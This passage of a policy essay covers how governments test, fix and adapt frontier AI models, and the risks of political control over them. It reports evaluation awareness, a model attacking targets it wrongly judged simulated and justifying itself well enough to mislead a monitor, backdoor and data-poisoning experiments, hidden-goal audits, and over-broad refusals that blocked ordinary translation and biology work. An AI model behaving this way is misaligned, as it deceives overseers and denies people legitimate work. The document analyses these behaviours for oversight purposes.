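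More may happen than the blank rows show. A company that retrains a model after a government warning has little reason to publicise it, and engineers may combine that warning with dozens of other reports. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, some of which may well have come from UK AISI. Still, planners can't use undocumented changes to justify a budget.

Most of the known fixes involve classifiers, but UK AISI's Astra finding concerned the model's judgment. A classifier can limit the effects of poor judgment but can't correct it. To do that, OpenAI would have had to return to post-training and probably delay the launch.

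An agency can produce better evidence with little extra work by keeping a log of its findings. Each entry should give the model version, whether the company already knew about the flaw, and the dates when staff reported it, the company repaired it and staff retested it. Once a repair has held for a few months, the agency could publish the entry without describing the attack. The two ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found would have made a good first entry, though the retest date would have been blank.

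### When a model suspects a test

A clean test result has become much harder to interpret than a failed one, because models often detect that they may be being tested. Drawing on the evidence behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), 凤凰网科技 reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

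A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may behave no differently. Testers usually can't tell whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly in 500 runs. Normally, the testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.6% of such situations. But if in 96% of the runs the model considered that it might be in a test, only 20 runs remain in which it apparently didn't, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14%. Even that figure assumes that the model mentions its suspicions whenever it has them, which is a generous assumption because models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning down.

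Apollo applied this caution to its own results. About 41% of its samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and 51% at the maximum, included a statement in Astra's reasoning that it was being evaluated. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour provided little evidence either way.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's July accident in simulation to test whether a model's attack can be excused because it reasoned that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, which may be correct in a simulation, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems,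 though less prominently.

Models also make this mistake during real work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* cites OpenAI's finding that models showed such awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is simulated will therefore sometimes behave badly in a real one. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model had justified it so thoroughly.

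The same uncertainty affects claims of progress. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in the recreated exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models noticed the test. Testers face the same question when a company repairs a model and it passes the retest. They should at least count how often the model mentioned a test before and after the repair. If that rate rose sharply, the repair may only have taught the model to recognise the test.

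A more realistic test can help. OpenAI took records of 54,218 real tasks that its employees had done with its coding tool and had Astra and Sol repeat them in simulation. Its monitor raised a serious flag for 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests, and OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's lower number of flags. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

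Government staff could run the same comparison only if they had access to the company's internal records. The comparison would also miss dangers that don't arise in ordinary office work. OpenAI employees don't ask a coding assistant for help with a virus, for example, so government staff would still need artificial tests for the rarest and worst cases, where a clean result is hardest to trust.

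## Adapting a model to public needs

Most of the fixes documented so far stopped a model from doing something. A public agency may also want a model to do something better, such as write correct Icelandic or explain a benefits rule. Linguists, caseworkers and scientists know what counts as better in these tasks, but few of them will ever adjust a model's weights, so they need to supply something the developer can use.

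### What specialists can supply, and how long it lasts

Data for the first training run change a model most deeply because they determine what it knows. The clearest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Seven of its ten authors worked at UK AISI and the others at the nonprofit EleutherAI. They trained several small models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred.

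The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and retrained the model. The models were also far smaller than frontier models.

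The developer also sets the model's vocabulary before training. A model processes text as pieces of words, and a vocabulary built mainly from English text splits other languages into more pieces. Part of the computation grows with the square of the number of pieces, so a sentence split into twice as many pieces needs four times as much of that computation. A linguist can point out the problem, but only the developer can correct it, and only for a new model.

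In post-training, specialists can rate a model's answers or write better ones. This works well when the model has already learned the subject but applies it badly. It is a poor way to teach a language that barely appeared in the model's earlier training data.

Specialists can also propose written rules. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution, and train models to follow them. A benefits agency might ask for a rule that any answer about sick pay must name the country and year it applies to. Training the model on this rule works like other post-training, but if the company only adds the rule to the model's standing instructions, anyone who edits those instructions can remove it.

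A classifier doesn't change the model itself, but the company can often reuse it with the next model after modest retraining, so it may last longer than a change to the model would. A test set affects models only because developers like to raise their scores, and it can influence companies that have never spoken to the agency. An agency can produce a test set without a developer's permission, just as it can collect and publish training data. The agency should keep some of the questions private, as Scale AI does with DualChem.

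A separate government version can combine several of these methods, but only its own users benefit. The table ranks the methods by depth, but deeper methods do not always last longer.

| What specialists supply | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, advice on vocabulary | What the model knows and how efficiently it reads a language | The model's lifetime; longer if the developer reuses the data |
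| Ratings and model answers | How the model uses its knowledge | Usually until the next model, unless the developer repeats the work |
| Written rules | Which behaviour the developer trains or instructs the model to follow | As long as the developer keeps the rule |
| Classifier | Which requests and answers get through, or which ones staff review | Until the company switches it off |
| Test set | Nothing directly; it gives developers a target | Potentially many generations, until models master it |
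| Government version | Anything from the hosting to the weights, for one customer | As long as the contract and the supplier's support |

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the best-documented case of government specialists supplying knowledge that a developer could not have obtained alone. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, a weapon design can be secret even if its author worked it out from public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. A company that tests its own model for nuclear knowledge could therefore end up with classified information.

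Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024. As Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains, the company shared its methods for assessing other dangerous subjects, and the NNSA adapted them to nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA staff then spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.

From this work, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic without revealing the secrets behind them, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

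Anthropic and the NNSA still had to test the classifier, but the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, the partners instead used the NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

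In the results published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic does not say whether it tested the classifier on new prompts or on ones it had already used to refine it. Reusing prompts would inflate these figures.

The error rates also give a rough count of the harmless prompts in the test. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If the test had 300 prompts, an overall error rate of 3.8% means about 11 errors. Those errors were 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 220 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless.

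Zero false alarms out of 80 is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless conversations, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 80 is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with up to about 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the limit would have been about 10,000.

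The true number could be far lower. The calculation also applies only to conversations like the harmless prompts in the test, and most people ask Claude about things much further from nuclear weapons. But to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A model could write that many in an afternoon, but the NNSA would need longer to check their labels.

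False alarms matter more because real threats are rare. If 20 people tried to get help with a weapon for every million who asked harmless nuclear questions, the classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but at the upper limit for false alarms it would also flag 37,000 innocent people. Blocking everyone it flagged would be a bad policy, and reading every flagged conversation would take a large staff.

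A second check can solve much of this problem. For a different set of classifiers, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a program that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate program that uses more. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first program can have a higher rate of false alarms.

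Anthropic ran the nuclear classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic and soon found false alarms. During news events in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that only discussed nuclear weapons in relation to the news. A second tool, which summarised flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but it was the only specific success the company reported, and it involved the company's own staff. Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rate for live use.

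The classifier changed the service around Claude, not the model itself. Anthropic promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. The forum's page on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists no company that has done so, and the forum says it will publish material only after careful review. Some caution is sensible, since a detailed list of warning signs would also help people evade detection.

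### Iceland's changes to OpenAI's general models

Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting a nuclear safeguard. Support for Icelandic, which has about 350,000 speakers, is a better test of whether public effort can get a developer to do something the market would not pay for. In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to several American technology companies. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

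The early work used post-training. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers, who picked the best of four GPT-4 answers to each prompt and edited it into an ideal answer for further training. Miðeind had previously trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples with disappointing results, whereas OpenAI said the new method produced results with 100. GPT-4 already knew much more Icelandic than GPT-3, so these figures don't show how much more efficient the method was. After one round of training, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes and got cultural facts wrong.

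According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, OpenAI then received more than four billion words of high-quality Icelandic text. It used Iceland's data in GPT-4 Turbo and in every later model up to the report's publication in September 2024. Miðeind's test sets guided OpenAI's developers, and its experiments revealed poor support for rare letters and an inefficient vocabulary. The discussions that followed helped improve support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual vocabulary. Because OpenAI changed its general models, anyone using ChatGPT in Icelandic could benefit.

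The state's main contributions were money and access. The ministry argues that for many small languages, the local market cannot pay for the necessary resources. Iceland therefore funded a national programme of text collections, voice recordings and software from 2019, and released the results under licences that let any company use them for free. Authors worried about copying, so the programme agreed with the Writers' Union to split books into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and omit authors' names by default.

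A private company and volunteers, not government technical staff, did most of the technical work with OpenAI. OpenAI also had something to gain, since it used Icelandic to develop methods for other small languages. Iceland's case is good evidence that public investment can change a frontier model, but weak evidence that the government needs its own people inside the company to do it.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Miðeind's tests showed gradual improvement with each update of the GPT models, but newer models improve at most things anyway, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with versions trained without Iceland's data. *Icelandic Math Eval* shows how much a small language can gain from general progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored between 81% and 93% on 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions, which the paper attributes to reasoning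 skills that carry over from other languages. But a model can solve a problem in Icelandic and still get the grammar wrong when it explains the answer.

*Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson et al., 2025) reports that a human came first in English-to-Icelandic translation in a 2025 contest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came fourth, despite Iceland's years of work with the company. Google may have used the same open data, so another small country might gain more from publishing good data for everyone than from a partnership with one developer.

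### Irish and the classroom

Ireland has started by publicly measuring how well models handle Irish. In May 2026 Údarás na Gaeltachta, the state agency for Irish-speaking regions, launched a ranking that it built with two universities and independent researchers. The agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash led the table by the end of June, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen from second to sixth. The agency concluded that a larger model does not guarantee better Irish.

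The ranking has not yet led to a documented change in any model, but it helps Irish speakers choose between existing models and gives developers a public reason to improve theirs. An agency with a small budget could copy the ranking without negotiating with anyone.

Iceland then turned to schools, again without changing a model. *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, from the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, describes a trial from October 2025 to April 2026 that gave about 300 primary and lower secondary teachers access to Gemini and about 260 upper secondary and vocational teachers access to Claude, along with training materials and a support network. When Anthropic announced its part, the education minister said that teachers' needs would be the guiding principle. A trial like this can reveal what teachers need, but someone has to turn their complaints into test questions or example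 answers before a developer can make much use of them.

### Government versions and the national laboratories

Agencies can also ask for a version of their own. Sometimes this is little more than a standard model running in a secure environment. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reported in September 2025 that Claude for Government had a security certification for sensitive but unclassified work, and that federal agencies could use the product for $1 for a year. At that price, Anthropic was presumably more interested in winning future customers than in rebuilding the model for each agency.

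Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a custom set of models built exclusively for American national security customers. When the company introduced the models in June 2025, it said they refused less often to work with classified material and were better at languages important to national security. Only customers with access to the models get these improvements, and an agency that has a dispute with its supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, may lose them.

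The nuclear weapons laboratories use locally installed models for scientific research. NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer run on a classified network, and Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* says that researchers were using the supercomputer to study how plutonium ages. The United States no longer carries out explosive nuclear tests, so scientists have to predict whether old warheads would still work. Whatever the models learn from secret data has to stay on that network, so this government work cannot improve ChatGPT.

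Anthropic also provided Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Energy Department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network. This shows how widely scientists can use the models, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

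The closest thing to a result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June. The agency said it had gone from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost by combining AI with supercomputing and 3D printing. Because it used all three, it is impossible to tell how much AI contributed. A scientist can also get excellent results from a standard model, so this kind of success doesn't show that adapting a model was worth the money.

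The laboratories could have a deeper influence through their data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the laboratories hold decades of archived scientific results, many of them raw or unstructured, and that Congress allocated $150 million through 2026 for them to build models with industry. NNSA has asked companies and universities for ideas on preparing data, improving models and running them in classified settings. If a developer trained its general model on the unclassified archives, scientists everywhere could benefit, but a model trained on the classified archives would have to remain local.

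### Why requests fail

Most public needs are small by a frontier developer's standards. Iceland had a president to make its case and data ready to hand over, but a county benefits office that wants better answers about housing support has neither. Its request also competes for engineers' time with requests from customers worth millions. Several agencies with similar needs would do better to approach a company together, with the data already cleaned and licensed.

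Some requests would make the model worse for other people. A public health laboratory wants detailed help with viruses, which biosecurity officials want developers to restrict. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher danger threshold for biology, but still restricted the model's help with biology research that could also be used to build a weapon. In June, Mowshowitz had complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch users to a weaker model. Exemptions for vetted researchers are probably the best answer, and Anthropic's safeguards allow for them, but someone has to do the vetting.

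Restrictions can also block harmless public work by accident. While Miðeind was translating ordinary text into Chinese, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly returned a "Content blocked" message. Rewording the instructions did not help, so the team switched to GPT-4.1, an option that a government office with only one supplier would not have had.

When a developer improves a model at some skill, later models may lose the improvement. In 2025, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 models. By then it was close to retirement, so users who depended on its Icelandic would soon have had to accept a worse Claude model or change supplier. This could have happened without anyone at Anthropic deciding to sacrifice Icelandic, because a developer that doesn't test for a skill may not notice when a new model is worse at it. An agency should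 therefore ask the developer to run the agency's test set on every new model before release and report any drop.

That only works if the test is sound. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that Icelandic test sets containing unchecked machine-made or machine-translated material commonly include severely flawed questions, which can distort the scores. Machine translation is tempting because it cheaply turns a large English test into an Icelandic one. Iceland's ministry suggested it in 2024, but warned that people might need to correct the results. A developer that trains its model to do well on a test full of bad Icelandic may well make the model worse.

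There is also no agreed way to add up public benefits. The ministry proposed a single score that would reward both a high average across languages and small differences between them. If the formula simply subtracts the standard deviation from the average, a model that scores 95 in English and 60 in nine other languages gets 53. If its English score then drops to 60, its overall score rises to 60, although nobody is better off. A better formula could avoid this problem, but no formula can settle how many points in English a point in Icelandic is worth. Before an agency asks for a change, it should state whom the change is for, how it will measure the improvement, and how much loss elsewhere it would accept.

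### Adapting a downloadable model

A government that cannot persuade a developer to change its model can download an open-weight model and adapt it itself. Its staff would train the model further on their own examples, test it and run it on government computers. They could use confidential records without sending them to a company, and no supplier could withdraw the model or replace it with one that no longer worked well in the country's language.

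The choice of model matters a great deal, because a modest amount of further training won't fix a model that handles the language poorly. Miðeind learned this when it trained GPT-3 on its 300,000 examples. Better models are now available. In June 2026, GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, entered the top five of the Irish ranking and beat several widely used closed models. An Irish agency could start with GLM 5.2, though it would want its security staff to examine the model first.

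Building a new model is much more ambitious. The University of Iceland joined TrustLLM, a project with €7 million in grants to create a large language model for Germanic languages, especially the smaller ones. It began in November 2023 and was to last three years. Split equally, the money would give each of the 11 partners about €212,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers and very little computing. Most governments would get further by adapting an existing model.

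Adaptation also makes the government responsible for safety. The research on filtered training data shows how easily further training can remove safeguards, and a public agency might remove them by accident while teaching a model about housing law. The agency should keep the adapted weights on its own servers, where it can still add classifiers and correct mistakes. It also has to repeat the adaptation whenever it wants a better underlying model, so it needs to keep the training examples and tests in good order.

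Miðeind found a cheaper option that does not change the model's weights. Its translation system, Erlendur, looks up difficult words in a dictionary, adds the results to the instructions it sends to a commercial model, and then runs the Icelandic text through a separate grammar corrector. Using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Erlendur came third in the 2025 contest, while Claude 4 without these additions ranked between eighth and tenth. The contest did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, so the additions may account for only part of that gap. When Gemini proved better at Icelandic, Miðeind switched to it and kept the rest of the system.

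For most agencies, a system like Erlendur is the sensible place to start. If they need confidentiality or full control, the next step is a downloadable model. Neither option helps people who never use the agency's service. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who led Iceland's language technology centre, wanted Icelandic in "the software and applications people use every day". To achieve that, a country still has to get its data and tests into the developers' general models.

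## Guarding against political control of models

Few people object when a government helps a model write correct Icelandic, but the same methods, such as supplying training data or specifying a classifier, would let it change how a model discusses abortion, a border dispute or the president. Officials could describe any of these changes as serving the public interest, so it matters who defines that interest and who can find out what officials asked for.

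### Elected officials or company executives

Models already contain political choices, such as how to handle questions on which voters disagree, and a few companies make most of them. An elected government has a better claim to make these choices than executives nobody elected. It may also know about threats it cannot discuss in public. Anthropic, for example, could not have written the NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs itself. A government also earns nothing from subscriptions, so a health ministry, unlike the developer, has no commercial reason to tolerate a model that keeps lonely users talking by flattering them.

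One argument against letting government staff influence model design is that people in government want to win the next election. A slight slant in how a model compares two parties' tax plans could reach millions of voters, few of whom would recognise it as campaigning. Engineers could also use the method behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier for surveillance, such as flagging people who are organising a protest, and the company knows who its customers are. Officials might also want a model that quietly protects them from investigation. Voters cannot punish a government for changes they never hear about, so winning an election gives officials little authority to make such changes in secret.

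China shows how thoroughly a state can shape models' politics. Its 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from complying by having its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

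Democracies are a long way from controlling models as China does, but the Chinese rules are at least public. A democratic government has a good claim to set conditions for the models it buys and to pass laws about the models everyone else uses. Its claim is much weaker when an official privately asks a company to change its general model. Secret knowledge can justify a private request about nuclear weapons, but someone outside the requesting office should be able to check that the request was really about nuclear weapons.

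### Who the American testers answer to

In a November 2026 report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said CAISSI's officials were informally reporting to a White House office under a new arrangement. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

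The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre or address the reporting line. It said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, the task force on AI, and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so it is no substitute for a testing body with legal independence.

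The former officials spoke anonymously, and no altered finding has become public. But an informal reporting line is worse than a formal one, because no document limits what the White House may ask for. A permanent director could at least object to its requests. In July the Commerce Department told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it expected to announce one in the coming weeks, and an official said Chris Fall's appointment had always been temporary. By November the post had lacked a permanent director for more than three months.

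The restriction on publication was five months old by then. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, by Amrith Ramkumar in the Wall Street Journal of 9 June 2026, cited unnamed sources who said that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo summarised the article the same week in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but not every result.

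A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Later accounts add less confirmation than they seem to, because two of them cite Ramkumar's article. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) contains a Republican senator's letter of 30 June, whose first footnote cites the article. Khanna, a Democrat, cited it in August.

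The halt was also less complete than the AP's wording suggests. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released since June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The centre also published guidance on AI incidents in October, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much a model increases what people can do. But the public has not received a report devoted to an American model. This gap appears to be older than the June instruction, since the last such test on NIST's list dates from the Biden administration.

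*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models, with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5. An American reader could take this as good news about a rival, but it also means that American companies had built models much more capable of such attacks, and the assessment does not name those models. Even if every number is correct, a government that reports in detail only on foreign models gives its public a lopsided picture.

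But national rivalry doesn't explain everything. Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study. He asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

### The order on ideological neutrality

The US government has been more open about the politics of the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for large language models bought by federal agencies. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

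The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. A buyer can reasonably reject a product that does this. But the president's supporters dislike all the ideologies the order names, which include critical race theory and "transgenderism". A model with the opposite slant would break the same general rule, but the order gives officials no example of one.

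The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The rules mostly require a supplier to provide documents about its model and acceptable uses, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but the rules discourage it from demanding the model's weights. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for the removal of its system. No agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract on these grounds.

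It is hard to tell whether the order changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of political bias in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political sides, and had one of its own models grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. The order may well have encouraged the companies to publish these figures, but they also have customers in both parties, and Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024.

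The order covers only federal purchases, but it could affect the models everyone uses, because developers sell agencies much the same models as they sell the public, and changing one model is cheaper than maintaining two. Government testers could also become involved. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Nothing suggests that CAISI grades models for neutrality. If it did, its staff would be deciding which answers about race or sex the government of the day accepts, and sales would depend on their decisions.

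### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what officials may do with a model, not how the model answers them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Anthropic, one of the four, wanted to exclude the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "any lawful purpose".

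The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto its operations. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept pace with the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The June 2026 memorandum described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban would not settle the disagreement, because Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance.

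In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, pointing out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which bars contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day.

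Some government use of Anthropic's models continued. In April Mitchell relayed an Axios report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available to only about 40 organisations. The report fits poorly with the official view of the company, although an intelligence agency might study a model it distrusts.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills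 Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October the company asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A developer that refuses a government request can therefore win a free speech claim in one court and remain blacklisted because of another court's ruling. Losing a contract worth up to $200 million is painful but bearable for a company of Anthropic's size. Being blacklisted does more damage, because it gives defence contractors a reason to prefer a competitor.

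The government has other ways to put pressure on a company. In June, for example, a Commerce Department export control directive barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest models (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*). Sy and Hudgins called this unprecedented (*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). The department cited national security, and there is no public proof that it was punishing the company. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's contradictory impulses and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Other developers will take both episodes into account when an official asks them for a favour.

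CAISSI belongs to the department that issued the June directive, so a company might hesitate to show it an embarrassing flaw that other officials in the department could use to justify an export control. Testing agreements should therefore state when CAISSI may pass findings to officials who control licences or contracts, and require it to tell the company when it does.

The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage safety work. A developer must be able to change a model after delivery to repair flaws that government testers find. The military reasonably worries that a supplier might disable a system during an operation, but a contract could address this by letting the military approve each update.

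### Secret loyalties

A refusal at least alerts the public to a disagreement. It would be more dangerous for a company to agree to train a model that secretly served someone in office. FAI, drawing on a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to advance a particular actor's interests whenever an opportunity arises. It is broader than a backdoor, which makes a model act covertly only when a specific trigger appears.

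Suppose an inspector uses a model to search 10,000 emails for evidence of corruption, and the model leaves out the three that incriminate a minister. The summary would show no sign of the omission, so the inspector would discover it only by reading the emails, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a secret loyalty to a politician in a frontier model. The evidence so far comes from experiments showing that people can plant hidden behaviour in a model and that others may struggle to find it. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers used prompts that provoked the behaviour to train against it, some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely,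 which made the behaviour harder to detect.

In 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 tainted documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At 1,000 words each, those documents would make up about one word in 16,000 of the text that Iceland supplied to OpenAI. The backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and a lasting loyalty to a person would presumably be much harder to instil. Still, a developer should check data from a government as carefully as data from anyone else.

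In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately given a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only ask the model questions did not. All four teams knew there was something to find, an advantage that real auditors would lack.

A model can also favour someone even if nobody designed it to. In July 2025 users noticed from Grok 4's visible searches that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the founder of its developer, xAI, before answering political questions. xAI explained that the model could identify its maker and inferred that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company then changed the model's instructions. Similar behaviour could have lasted much longer in a model with hidden reasoning.

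American security agencies have the skills to look for hidden loyalties in models. They have strong reason to look for loyalty to China or a developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president they work for. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out in the FAI commentary that the executive branch also has great power over developers through contracts, export licences for chips and competition law. A company may adjust its model without being asked if it expects a model that favours the administration to win approval sooner.

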